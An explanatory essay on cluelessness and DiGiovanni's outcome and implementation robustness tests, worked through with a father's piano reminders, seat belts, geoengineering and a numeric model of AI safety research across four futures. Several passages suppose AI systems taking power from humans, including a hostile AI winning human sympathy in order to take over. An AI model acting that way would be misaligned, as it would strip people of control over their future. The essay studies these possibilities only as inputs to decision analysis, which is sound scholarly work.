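# Outcome robustness and implementation robustness: two tests for interventions under deep uncertainty

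## Why good intentions do not settle whether an intervention helps

Outcome robustness and implementation robustness are two tests that help judge whether an action meant to improve the world does more good than harm. They consider all of the action's effects, including those nobody can estimate well. The tests grew out of debates in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find how their money and working time can do the most good. They matter most to people who care about the distant future.

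Suppose a donor funds research on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. The donor chose the researchers with care and wants nothing in return, but the donation could still do more harm than good overall. An intervention is an action someone takes to improve the world, such as this donation. Its *sign* is positive if the world goes better with it than without it, and negative if the world goes worse.

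AI safety work could still do more harm than good. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that it might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk that the donor wants to lower. Even full success might not make the outcome better, since some humans might use control of the future worse than some AI systems would. Effects that work against an intervention's purpose, or against total value, are called backfire.

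A donor who only wanted to cover the researchers' rent could ignore these doubts, because that goal is easy to check. But the doubts matter for impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. Every consequence then counts, including those far removed from the original act. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) retells a story from a priest in Passau, whose predecessor as the cathedral's music director said that he had rescued Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

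### Risk and deep uncertainty

A casino can run a business without knowing where the ball will land on a roulette wheel, because it knows the 37 pockets and the chance of each. The tool for such cases is *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A gambler who bets one euro on a single roulette number gains 35 euros with probability 1/37 and loses the euro with probability 36/37. The bet's expected value is 35/37 − 36/37, a loss of about 2.7 cents. Under standard decision theory, a person should pick the action with the highest expected value. An impartial altruist can use the same formula, replacing euros with a measure of how good the world is.

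The donor has no record of earlier transitions to superhuman AI from which to estimate frequencies, people disagree about how safety research changes what companies do, and the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. This is *deep uncertainty*, in which people cannot agree on, or justify, the probabilities, the causal model or the list of outcomes. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. Mogensen uses Knight's distinction against what he calls the "Naïve Response", the view that ignorance of the future is harmless because one can always maximise expected value. That response assumes precise probabilities, which Mogensen thinks the evidence often does not warrant.

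### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* means having no justified view on which of two actions has the better total consequences. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman raised this as an objection to judging actions by their consequences, arguing that most of those consequences lie in a future that nobody can foresee.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves considers a trivial good deed, helping an old lady across the road. The help changes where both people are on the pavement for the rest of their journeys. That delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who lives a different life and has different descendants. These effects do not fade over time.

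We also can't expect the later effects to cancel out. If each one adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the average size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. It is about 80 units after 10,000 effects and about 160 after 40,000, far more than the value of the old lady's safe crossing.

Greaves nonetheless thinks that cases like this one pose no problem for choice, because expected value behaves differently from actual value. Suppose that helping might lead to history E₁ and not helping to history E₂. It might equally be the other way round, and nothing favours one story over its mirror image. Give each story the same probability q, and the contribution of these histories to the difference in expected value is

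q[v(E₁) − v(E₂)] + q[v(E₂) − v(E₁)] = 0.

The unforeseeable effects drop out, and the foreseeable ones decide.

The step relies on a *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman and many other philosophers reject the principle because it gives contradictory answers when applied without limits. For example, someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of one half, or list n colours and give it 1/n. Greaves grants that the unlimited principle is false but argues that some restricted version must be true. Without one, nobody could say that an unexamined coin has an even chance of landing heads, and the statistics behind medical trials would have no starting point.

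Matters are worse when the two stories are not mirror images. Greaves speaks of *complex cluelessness* when three conditions hold:

- there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other;
- there are also some reasons to think the opposite;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

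Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the children's deaths that the nets prevent. They leave out how the survivors affect population size, directly and through later births, and whether a larger population is good or bad. They also leave out the possibility that outside funding weakens the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Each of these effects could be larger than the one they count. The principle of indifference does not help, because the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetric with the arguments that it has too few.

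The AI safety donor is in the same position. The way in which research might prevent an accident and the way in which it might breed complacency are different mechanisms, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally strong. (One reply to Greaves, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, denies that the line between simple and complex cases holds at all, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.)

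Greaves herself points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also meets the three conditions, yet most people make such choices without feeling clueless. The worry about charity may therefore be exaggerated, or the donor's question may differ in some way from a choice of career.

### Crucial considerations and unawareness

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a 2014 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests why good intentions may not be enough. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and have had plenty of feedback on what works, but nobody has had feedback on attempts to improve the next billion years. People who pursue that aim should therefore expect to keep running into *crucial considerations*, facts or arguments that would reverse the verdict on an intervention if taken into account. Bostrom compares this to a hiker who is working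 out how much water to carry and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the careful work on the route worthless.

Such discoveries can come in series. Bostrom works through the question of whether to fund nanotechnology:

- Yes, because it promises better medicine and cleaner energy.
- No, because it could produce new weapons of mass destruction.
- Yes, because someone will build it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
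- No, because they are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare.
- Yes, because serious preparation begins only once a large project is under way, and an early start makes for a longer project.
- No, because it would be safer to have superhuman AI first, which could remove the dangers of nanotechnology.

He continues the reasoning from there and sees no reason to think that the last step he reached is the final one. A donor who stops at any step has an answer, but it depends on where they stopped.

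Considerations the donor has not yet thought of are a case of *unawareness*. Burkhard Schipper's survey of the formal economics literature, *Unawareness* (2014), describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A donor who wonders whether a safety law will pass lacks information, but one who has never thought that laws might matter lacks the concept and so cannot assign a probability to the law passing.

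Unawareness takes two forms. First, there are outcomes nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni puts these into a "catch-all" hypothesis that covers every possible world outside the known list. Second, some outcomes on the list are described only coarsely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI fills all of reachable space with paperclips and one in which it leaves humans one per cent of that space. Splitting the entry into finer ones helps a little, but the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features used to split them, and each category is still vague.

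DiGiovanni doubts that the unknown outcomes resemble the known ones, because people do not come across hypotheses at random. Those who like to act may think more readily of reasons why acting helps, while the risk-averse may notice the dangers. Friends, reading habits and intellectual fashion also affect which hypotheses people come across. Suppose that a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds learns that the campaign might help a hostile AI to win human sympathy and take over. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to decide how much more bad news of that sort, if any, the campaigner should now expect among the possibilities still undiscovered.

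Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill reply that unawareness is no special threat to expected value, since ordinary uncertainty is also a lack of information and people routinely make trade-offs under it. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, answers that a roulette player can at least describe exactly what they are trading for what. A donor weighing "humans keep control" against "AI takes over" can't describe the trade-off that precisely.

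### Imprecise probabilities and the maximality rule

If no single probability distribution is justified, one option is to use *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a person's beliefs as a set of distributions that are all compatible with the evidence. Each distribution gives an action its own expected value, so the action has a range of expected values instead of one.

DiGiovanni's illustration uses two distributions over two finer versions of a coarse outcome, one with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other with these weights swapped. In the donor's case, the coarse outcome is that AI companies adopt the research. In one finer version, they use it to catch dangerous behaviour. In the other, it gives them false confidence and they release riskier systems. We can assign these invented values of +10 and −5, compared with no grant.

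- If careful use has probability 0.8, the grant's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7.
- If careful use has probability 0.2, it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2.

The grant is better than doing nothing on one distribution and worse on the other. Under the *maximality rule*, one action counts as better than another only if its expected value is higher on every distribution in the set. By this rule, neither the grant nor doing nothing is better than the other.

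This differs from a tie, which any sure benefit to one option would break. Adding a sure benefit of one unit to the grant changes the two figures to +8 and −1, so the comparison remains unsettled.

The rule still allows some comparisons. If the donor could limit the harm from complacency to −1, the grant would score +7.8 and +1.2, beating inaction on both distributions. The donor could also average the two original results. Equal weights give +2.5, which favors funding, but the average turns negative if the more pessimistic distribution gets more than 7/9 of the weight. DiGiovanni objects that any such weighting brings back the arbitrary precision that the set of distributions was meant to avoid.

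Mogensen applies the maximality rule to charity. Granting a wish to a seriously ill child through the Make-A-Wish Foundation costs about $7,500 on average. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that spending $757 to $3,197 on bednets does as much good as preventing the death of a child under five. Yet Mogensen argues that, once indirect effects count, a person who cares only about the total good need not prefer either the nets or the wishes. He defends the rule as plausible, but not as the only reasonable one, and others dispute it.

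How much this matters for the donor depends on how far apart the distributions are. Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, do not think any reasonable set contains a distribution on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, the donor's lowest figure is still well above zero. DiGiovanni thinks they understate the potential for backfire. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* accepts that such questions are hard but calls it premature to conclude that nobody could form a reasonable judgement on them, even after looking carefully.

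### The origin of the two tests

Much of this disagreement is over the factual question of how well anyone understands what a given intervention does. In the 2026 summary, DiGiovanni sets out the argument from unawareness in three premises. The first is that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an idealised reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would find its expected value higher. The second is that we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, and the third is that our understanding is that coarse.

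The two tests address the last premise by distinguishing the ways understanding can fail. DiGiovanni credits the framework to Anni Leskelä. It first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 June 2025, in the third post of DiGiovanni's sequence on unawareness. On 28 November 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with preventing extreme suffering, published it separately as DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*.

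Both tests refer to a *target variable*, the feature of the world that the intervention is meant to change, such as the probability of human extinction. Any other feature that the intervention changes is an *off-target variable*.

An intervention has **outcome robustness** if changing its target variable in the intended direction would be good on balance, and if the case for this does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate.

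**Implementation robustness:** the intervention moves the target variable the intended way and does not move off-target variables in ways that might outweigh the benefit.

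## What the two tests require

Outcome robustness requires that changing the target variable would be good on balance. DiGiovanni splits implementation robustness into two conditions: (i) the intervention moves the target in the right direction, and (ii) its effects on other variables do not threaten to outweigh the benefit.

For DiGiovanni, robustness is a matter of degree, and an intervention is more robust when the case for it depends less on hard-to-estimate factors. Robustness therefore depends on the reasons for expecting a good result as well as on the result, so a donation that does good by luck is not robust.

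Policy studies use "implementation robustness" in another sense. In *A Conceptual Review of Public Policy Robustness*, which draws on 52 documents, the term concerns the tools and mechanisms that keep a policy performing while officials carry it out. A policy that is very robust in this sense could still consistently do harm.

### Four cases

Suppose a father thinks more piano practice would be good for his daughter and reminds her to practise every evening. The intervention is the reminder, and the target variable is how many minutes she practises each day. Total value, in this example, is how well life goes for everybody in their building.

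DiGiovanni illustrates the tests with a diagram of four cases. Arrows run from the intervention to the target variable, and from there to total value. In the first case, the intervention succeeds. The reminder gets the daughter to practise more, the practice is good for her, and nothing else changes.

The father might instead be wrong about the target. His daughter is already short of sleep, so the extra practice leaves her worse off, even though the reminder works as he planned. Or he might be right about practice but wrong about the reminder, because the nagging annoys her and she practises less than if he had said nothing. Finally, she might practise more and benefit, while the reminders start weekly quarrels that do the family more harm than the practice does good.

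The father could probably find out which case he is in by paying attention for a month. The AI safety donor faces the same possible failures but can't find out this way, and has much less evidence with which to rule them out.

### The tests as parts of a sum

A formula that interprets the definitions makes their structure easier to see. DiGiovanni doesn't give this formula, but DiGiovanni's worked model of AI safety research adds up effects in a similar way.

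ΔV = (v × ΔT) + (w₁ × ΔX₁) + (w₂ × ΔX₂) + …

Here ΔV is the change in total value compared with not acting, ΔT is the change in the target variable, and v is the value of one extra unit of the target. The X's are the off-target variables, and each w is the value of one extra unit of its corresponding X.

Outcome robustness concerns the sign of v. Condition (i) of implementation robustness concerns the sign of ΔT, and condition (ii) concerns everything after the first bracket. With some invented numbers, the four cases look like this:

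| Case | Value per extra minute | Change in minutes | Side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.2 | +10 | 0 | +2 |
| Wrong view of the target | −0.2 | +10 | 0 | −2 |
| Wrong effect on the target | +0.2 | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmful side effects | +0.2 | +10 | −3 | −1 |

The formula treats every extra minute as equally valuable. This can only be roughly true, and only for small changes, because someone who has already practised scales for many hours in a day gains nothing from another hour.

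Where an effect enters the sum depends on what causes it. If the daughter's piano practice keeps the neighbours awake, that lowers v and so counts against outcome robustness, because the noise comes from the practice itself, whatever prompted it. The quarrels come from the reminder and would do damage even if she never touched the piano, so they are an off-target effect.

In the success case, only the target changes. DiGiovanni points out in a footnote that an intervention can be good even if it has off-target effects. We might have reason to think that those effects are good on balance, or that the benefit from the target outweighs any harm they do. Changing only the target is therefore sufficient for an intervention to be good, provided that v and ΔT have the right signs, but it is not necessary. If the quarrels do one unit of harm instead of three, the father's total is +1. If there are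 no quarrels and the evening conversation brings the two closer, which we can value at one unit, the total is +3.

Condition (ii) is often the hardest to establish, because the list of off-target variables has no natural end. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) illustrates this with safer seat belts:

- Seat belts prevent injuries and deaths, which is good.
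- The people they save go on eating meat, including over a thousand chickens in a lifetime, which may be worse.
- Safer cars encourage driving, and so the building of car parks. The essay counts this as a benefit, because wild animals would otherwise have lived short lives and died painfully on that land.
- More driving also means more greenhouse gases, and climate change could cause political instability that makes compromise harder in the far future.

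If road deaths are the target variable v, the effect on chickens is a result of changing v, because any measure that kept the same people alive would also have it. The car parks are an off-target effect because they result from the extra driving. Seat belts therefore raise doubts under both tests, and evidence that they save lives doesn't resolve either doubt.

The essay also suggests a statistical way to allow for undiscovered considerations. In its example, a boy called Andrew sees people giving blood and scores the idea −1 because it involves needles. Over the years he finds five more considerations, which he scores +3, −5, −2, +10 and −1. His running total changes sign three times and ends at +4. If he treats the five discoveries as a random sample of all those he might make, their mean is +1 with a standard error of 2.6, which tells him very little about the next one. A hundred discoveries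 would give him a much better estimate.

This works only if the known considerations resemble the unknown ones, which DiGiovanni doubts. The essay also concedes that later discoveries might tend to be larger than earlier ones, which would make the estimate less stable as Andrew learned more.

### Passing one test and failing both

Neither test implies the other, since v and ΔT are separate facts. The father could know that practice is good for his daughter but not know how to get her to do more of it. Or he could have a method that always works, such as paying her by the minute, but not know whether more practice would be good for her. DiGiovanni warns that people easily conclude that an intervention is robust after checking only one test, or after checking condition (i) and forgetting condition (ii).

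The tests are not completely separate, though, because whether side effects outweigh the intended benefit depends on the size of that benefit, and therefore on v. Quarrels that do one unit of harm are tolerable if the practice brings two units of benefit, but not if it brings only half a unit. A person who has no idea how good the outcome is can check condition (ii) only if the side effects are negligible or good.

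An intervention can fail both tests and still do good. Suppose the daughter is short of sleep and the reminders make her practise less. The father is wrong about both the target and his effect on it, but she gets to bed earlier, and the result is −0.2 × −10 = +2.

*Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009), a paper on diagrams of cause and effect, gives the general rule that the sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, so two negative arrows make a positive path. If any arrow has no sign, neither does the path. An arrow gets a positive sign only if the effect is monotonic, meaning that raising the cause never lowers the effect. By this strict standard, many arrows in real life have no sign.

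An intervention's failure on a robustness test usually means that its effect could be good or bad, not that it is harmful. A donor who can't tell whether human control of the future would be better than AI control has lost a reason to think that the grant does good. The grant could still be the best possible use of the money.

### How the verdict depends on the target

Suppose the father instead chose total value, which here means how well life goes for everybody in the building, as his target variable. Raising it is good by definition, so v equals 1 and outcome robustness is trivial. All his doubts about sleep, noise and nagging now concern whether the reminder raises the target.

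He could also choose the act itself and make the number of reminders his target. He controls this number, so condition (i) is trivially met. So is condition (ii), because every effect of a reminder is now an effect of the target. He then has only outcome robustness left to show, which here means showing that giving more reminders is good.

The reminder, its effects and ΔV are the same in all these descriptions. Choosing a target divides the uncertainty between the two tests but does not reduce it. So calling an intervention "outcome-robust" means little unless we also know the target variable.

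A useful target lies between these extremes, where different kinds of evidence bear on the two sides. Researchers who study programmes to prevent illness and social problems already work this way. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues, 2015) separates a programme's "action theory", or how it changes an intermediate variable, from its "conceptual theory", or how that variable affects the final outcome. A parenting course, for example, might change how parents manage the household, which might in turn affect their children's behaviour. Under the standards, researchers should test a programme's causal theory, but measuring side effects is listed only as desirable. Condition (ii) gets less attention there than condition (i), much as DiGiovanni warns.

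Another difficulty is that most targets are coarse. "Minutes of practice" covers both ten attentive minutes and ten minutes of sulking at the keyboard, which are not equally good for the daughter. If reminders mostly produce sulking, the value of practice in general is the wrong figure to use in the formula.

*Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses the same problem in EXACT, a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone. The researchers wanted to know whether rehabilitation improves leg use by making patients more active. They classed each patient's physical activity as low or high. To estimate how much activity contributes, they had to assume that every way of reaching a given activity level has the same effect on leg use. According to the paper, this assumption is at best approximately true in EXACT. "AI takes over" and "humans keep control"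 are much coarser categories than "high activity".

A narrower target would make one test easier to pass and the other harder. The father could aim at minutes of practice that his daughter enjoys. He would be more confident that these are good for her, but less confident that a reminder will produce them.

People may also be tempted to choose a target that guarantees the intervention will pass. DiGiovanni's *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* considers people who give up on judging the total effect of their actions and try to do good within a restricted domain. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with this, but only if they have reason to expect good overall in that domain and there are no large effects in other domains that are about as foreseeable but unclear in sign. The domain must also be natural. DiGiovanni is not persuaded by a demonstration that an intervention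 robustly helps a particular subset of digital minds if someone drew the subset's boundaries to get that result, but admits that the line between natural and contrived domains is subjective.

### What the doubts cost a precise reasoner

Someone willing to give precise probabilities can proceed without being sure that an intervention passes either test. Suppose a donor is 70 per cent sure that moving the target is good and 80 per cent sure that the grant moves it in the intended direction. Assume also that the two possible errors are independent, that gains and losses are equally large, and that there are no side effects.

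The grant does good if the donor is right on both points, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. It also does good if the donor is wrong on both, which has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. So the chance of a benefit is 0.62 and the chance of an equally large harm is 0.38. The expected benefit, as a share of what certain success would bring, is

0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24.

Multiplying the donor's margins of confidence on the two points gives the same figure, (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The doubts remove about three quarters of the value but leave it positive. If the stakes are large enough, the remaining 24 per cent may be far more than any other use of the money would achieve.

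This result depends on the assumptions. If a bad outcome would do three times as much harm as a good one would do good, the expected value becomes (0.7 − 0.9) × 0.6 = −0.12, and the donor should keep the money. Side effects with an expected value below −0.24 would also reverse the result.

If the two errors tend to occur together instead of independently, the expected benefit rises, because they cancel out when both occur. It reaches 80 per cent if the donor is wrong about the grant's effect only when also wrong about the target, and it falls to zero if the two errors never coincide.

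A person with imprecise probabilities may not accept the figure of 70 per cent. If they can say only that the probability that the target is good lies between 45 and 75 per cent, and the other assumptions of the first calculation stay the same, the expected benefit ranges from −6 to +30 per cent. Under the maximality rule, the grant is then neither better nor worse than doing nothing. If better evidence raised the lower limit from 45 to 55 per cent, the range would be +6 to +30 per cent and the grant would be better than doing nothing.

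If a reasoner uses precise probabilities, doubt about either test reduces the benefit by a known amount. With a range of probabilities, the verdict stays the same until the range reaches one half, at which point there is no verdict.

Even a favourable verdict shows only that the grant is better than doing nothing. DiGiovanni shows that this can matter when some options are not comparable. Suppose a modest project is worth +1 on both of two distributions, and a riskier one is worth +5 on one and −2 on the other. Only the modest project beats inaction on both. Yet the maximality rule gives no reason to prefer it to the riskier project, which scores higher on one distribution and lower on the other.

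### Why long causal chains fail

Most interventions reach their target through a series of steps, and the donor could be wrong about each of them. Suppose there are six steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working as intended and otherwise works in reverse. The expected benefit is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent of the benefit if every step were certain to work. If a failed step simply does nothing, the figure is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Adding more steps like these therefore reduces the expected benefit but does not by itself make it negative.

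*Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) explains how a long chain can do worse than that, using a distinction that goes back to David Lewis and that James Woodward developed. A causal relation is *insensitive* if it would survive many changes in the circumstances. For example, flipping a switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather, as long as there is electricity and the bulb works. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different genes and surroundings.

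A causal relation is *sensitive* if small changes in the circumstances would break it. In Greaves's example, helping an old lady across the road disturbs the traffic, which might lead to the birth of a particular child. But it would do so only because a huge number of other things also happened just as they did. Causal relations can be more or less sensitive.

Friederich thinks that people can ignore sensitive effects such as the father's evening reminders changing who will be born. If such effects counted, they might rule out implementation robustness for everything. He argues that countless other acts were just as necessary for the child's birth, and that there is normally no reason to expect the unforeseeable results of helping to be better or worse than those of walking on. He says the same about the possibility that a bednet saves a child who grows up to be a brutal military leader.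 If he is right, a side effect threatens condition (ii) only where there is some reason to expect it.

The trouble comes from insensitive effects, when several of them follow from one action and point in different directions. Friederich's main example is research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The research is supposed to help in six steps:

1. Scientists learn more about whether the method is feasible.
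2. They inform policymakers that the option exists.
3. Someone draws up concrete plans.
4. Someone carries them out by putting aerosols into the stratosphere.
5. The aerosols deflect some of the sunlight.
6. Temperatures end up lower than they would otherwise have been.

Many of these steps have other effects too. Once policymakers see geoengineering as a real option, they may try less hard to cut emissions, and the research could then lead to more warming overall. If temperature is the target variable, this would violate condition (i). The aerosols would also change rainfall, which falls under condition (ii). Neither effect requires an unlikely coincidence, so the donor can't ignore them as easily as the birth of an unknown child.

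Shorter chains that people have used many times are easier to check. Friederich cites GiveWell's analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bednets. GiveWell looked at whether the nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, distort local markets for nets, lead to unequal treatment within communities, or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. GiveWell could draw on the charity's past work, whereas geoengineering has no comparable record. Even a small trial of geoengineering might weaken the will to cut emissions, so collecting the evidence could itself have side effects.

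Greaves has recommended focusing on the long-term future as a response to complex cluelessness. Friederich replies that this does not escape the problem, since long-term projects depend on such chains too. He thinks that work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) usually has conflicting effects. He supports this with a series of plausible mechanisms but does not estimate how strong they are. Their strength matters because if, for example, the prospect of geoengineering weakened emission cuts only slightly, geoengineering research would still lower temperatures.

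He also doesn't conclude that nobody should work on existential risks, and he allows that some ways of reducing them may have no serious drawbacks. But he finds it surprisingly hard to name one. Even warning people about a neglected danger is risky, because it might give someone who wants to do harm a new idea.

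## A worked calculation for AI safety research

Friederich lists conflicting effects without estimating their size. DiGiovanni puts numbers on such effects for a line of AI safety research and asks whether the research makes the long-run future better. The answer depends on seven guesses. Changing one or two of them at a time gives six results, three positive and three negative.

### Four futures

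The model assumes that civilisation may soon settle into one of a few lasting conditions, which DiGiovanni calls attractor states. Someone's values become locked in, meaning that they go on shaping the future from then on. There are four possibilities:

- Rogue: AIs that have taken power from humans lock in their values and then start colonising space.
- Benevolent: relatively benevolent humans lock in their values and then start colonising space.
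- Malevolent: relatively malevolent humans do the same.
- Other: anything else happens.

Other is the model's *catch-all hypothesis*. It includes the futures nobody has thought of and some that are easy to name, such as one in which civilisation is destroyed and intelligent life evolves again. DiGiovanni groups these together to keep the model simple, and welcomes arguments that a finer breakdown would allow a verdict.

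The research affects only how likely each future is. The model assumes that it makes no appreciable difference to how good a future is once that future has arrived. Writing Δp for the change in a future's probability compared with not doing the research, and v for the future's value, the total is

ΔV = Δp(Rogue) × v(Rogue) + Δp(Benevolent) × v(Benevolent) + Δp(Malevolent) × v(Malevolent) + Δp(Other) × v(Other).

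Exactly one of the four futures will happen, so the four changes in probability must add up to zero. DiGiovanni estimates three of them, and the change for Malevolent is the negative of their sum.

This makes the target variable, the probability of Rogue, unlike minutes of piano practice. The daughter can practise more while everything else stays the same, but any probability that Rogue loses has to go to another future. Suppose the research makes Rogue less likely and no other future less likely. It then does good only if the futures that gain probability are worth more than Rogue on average, weighting each by how much it gains.

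### The seven guesses

The table gives DiGiovanni's ranges. A change of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Quantity | Range | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability of Rogue | −0.02 to +0.01 | The research may work as intended and inspire others. It may also speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or attract people who would have reduced the risk more in some other way. |
| Change in probability of Benevolent | −0.005 to +0.01 | If the research prevents or causes an AI takeover, the alternative was plausibly a future run by benevolent humans. |
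| Change in probability of Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | The research may affect the race between AI developers, which could lead to a war with new weapons of mass destruction. |
| Value of Rogue | 0 to 1 | This range defines the unit of value. |
| Value of Benevolent | 0.2 to 2 | Humans may differ from AIs in how much they reflect before locking in their values, how they approach philosophy and how well they cooperate. |
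| Value of Malevolent | −0.5 to +0.1 | Some human motives are frightening, even next to those one might expect of an AI. |
| Value of Other | −0.2 to +1.5 | If nobody from Earth colonises space, alien civilisations might, and the result could be better or worse. |

Zero has no special meaning on this scale. Adding the same amount to all four values would leave every result unchanged, because the changes in probability sum to zero.

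Two percentage points would be an enormous effect for one donor. But if a grant changed each probability by a thousandth as much, the total would also be a thousandth as large and would keep its sign. In this model, the size of a donation therefore does not affect whether it does good or harm.

### Six results

DiGiovanni picks three pairs of cases from these ranges. Each pair illustrates one way robustness can fail. In the table, R, B, M and O stand for the four futures.

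| Case | Δp(R) | Δp(B) | Δp(M) | Δp(O) | v(R) | v(B) | v(M) | v(O) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent is very good | −0.020 | +0.0100 | +0.001 | +0.0090 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.0058 |
| Benevolent is barely good | −0.020 | +0.0100 | +0.001 | +0.0090 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.0122 |
| Takeover becomes less likely | −0.005 | +0.0100 | +0.005 | −0.0100 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.0005 |
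| Takeover becomes more likely | +0.005 | +0.0100 | +0.005 | −0.0200 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| Only Benevolent gains | −0.002 | +0.0020 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| Other gains most | −0.002 | +0.0004 | 0 | +0.0016 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.0003 |

The top two cases concern outcome robustness. The research lowers the probability of an AI takeover by two percentage points in both, and they differ only in how good the benevolent human future is:

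- If Benevolent is worth 2.0, the total is −0.014 + 0.020 − 0.0002 + 0 = +0.0058.
- If Benevolent is worth 0.2, the total is −0.014 + 0.002 − 0.0002 + 0 = −0.0122.

DiGiovanni presents this as the question of whether Benevolent is better or worse than Rogue, but with these numbers Benevolent must be worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as Rogue, for the research to do any good. This is because only half of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent, and nearly all of the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing here.

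The bottom two cases concern side effects. The research lowers Rogue's probability by 0.2 percentage points in both:

- If all of that goes to Benevolent, the total is −0.0002 + 0.0012 = +0.0010.
- If a fifth goes to Benevolent and the rest to Other, the total is −0.0002 + 0.00024 − 0.00032 = −0.00028, which rounds to −0.0003.

The research breaks even when Benevolent gets three eighths of the probability. A donor could therefore do harm by funding it, even if they are right that it prevents takeovers and that a benevolent human future is much better than a takeover.

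Whether this is a side effect depends on why the probability of Other rises. If the research itself provokes an arms race that ends in war, the increase is an off-target effect. But perhaps any measure that prevented a takeover would leave the same risk of war. In that case, the problem is with the target and counts against outcome robustness. The sum is the same either way because it uses only the changes in probability, not their causes.

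### A closer look at the effect on the target

The middle two cases are meant to show what happens when an intervention moves its target the wrong way. In one the research makes takeover half a percentage point less likely, and in the other it makes takeover half a percentage point more likely:

- When takeover becomes less likely, the total is 0 + 0.006 − 0.0005 − 0.005 = +0.0005.
- When takeover becomes more likely, the total is 0 + 0.006 − 0.0005 − 0.010 = −0.0045.

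The first term in both sums is Rogue's contribution, which is zero because Rogue is worth 0, so changing its probability doesn't directly affect the total. The sign flips only because Other, which is worth 0.5, loses two percentage points instead of one.

The example still makes sense if we think of probability moving from Other, a fairly good future, to Rogue, a worthless one. But the harm depends on that probability coming from Other. If Malevolent's probability fell by 0.005 and Other's by only 0.010, the total would be 0 + 0.006 + 0.0005 − 0.005 = +0.0015. In that case, research that made takeover more likely would do three times as much good as the research in the table that made it less likely.

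The failure is clearer in a case with only two possible futures. Suppose Rogue is worth 0 and Benevolent is worth 1. The total is +0.01 if the research moves one percentage point of probability from Rogue to Benevolent, and −0.01 if it moves the same amount the other way. We know which future is better and the research has no side effects, so the sign depends entirely on whether it makes takeover less likely.

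### What the ranges allow

DiGiovanni stops at the six cases, but the ranges also determine some other figures. One is the result of taking the midpoint of every range. The probability of Rogue then falls by 0.005, Benevolent and Other gain 0.0025 each, and Malevolent stays the same. The midpoint values are 0.5 for Rogue, 1.1 for Benevolent and 0.65 for Other, so the total is

−0.0025 + 0.00275 + 0.001625 = +0.001875,

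or about +0.0019. Someone who wanted a single best guess might take this as a modest reason to fund the research.

That reason is fragile, because it depends on exactly where each range ends. Suppose the lowest plausible change for Other were −0.026 instead of −0.021. The midpoint for Other would then be zero, Malevolent would gain the 0.0025 that Other lost, and the total would fall to −0.00025. Nobody has evidence about the effects of AI safety research that distinguishes between those two endpoints.

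If we assume that the seven quantities can take any combination of values within their ranges, the total runs from about −0.085 at worst to +0.092 at best. The model does not include this assumption.

Oddly, AI takeover becomes one percentage point more likely in the combination that produces the best result and two percentage points less likely in the one that produces the worst. Both extremes are due to changes in the probability of Malevolent, which falls by 4.6 percentage points in the best case and rises by 4.6 in the worst. In the six cases above, it never changes by more than half a point, so letting everything vary freely exaggerates the uncertainty. If we hold Malevolent's probability fixed and let everything else vary, the range shrinks to between −0.035 and about +0.037, which is less than half as wide but still includes both positive and negative values.

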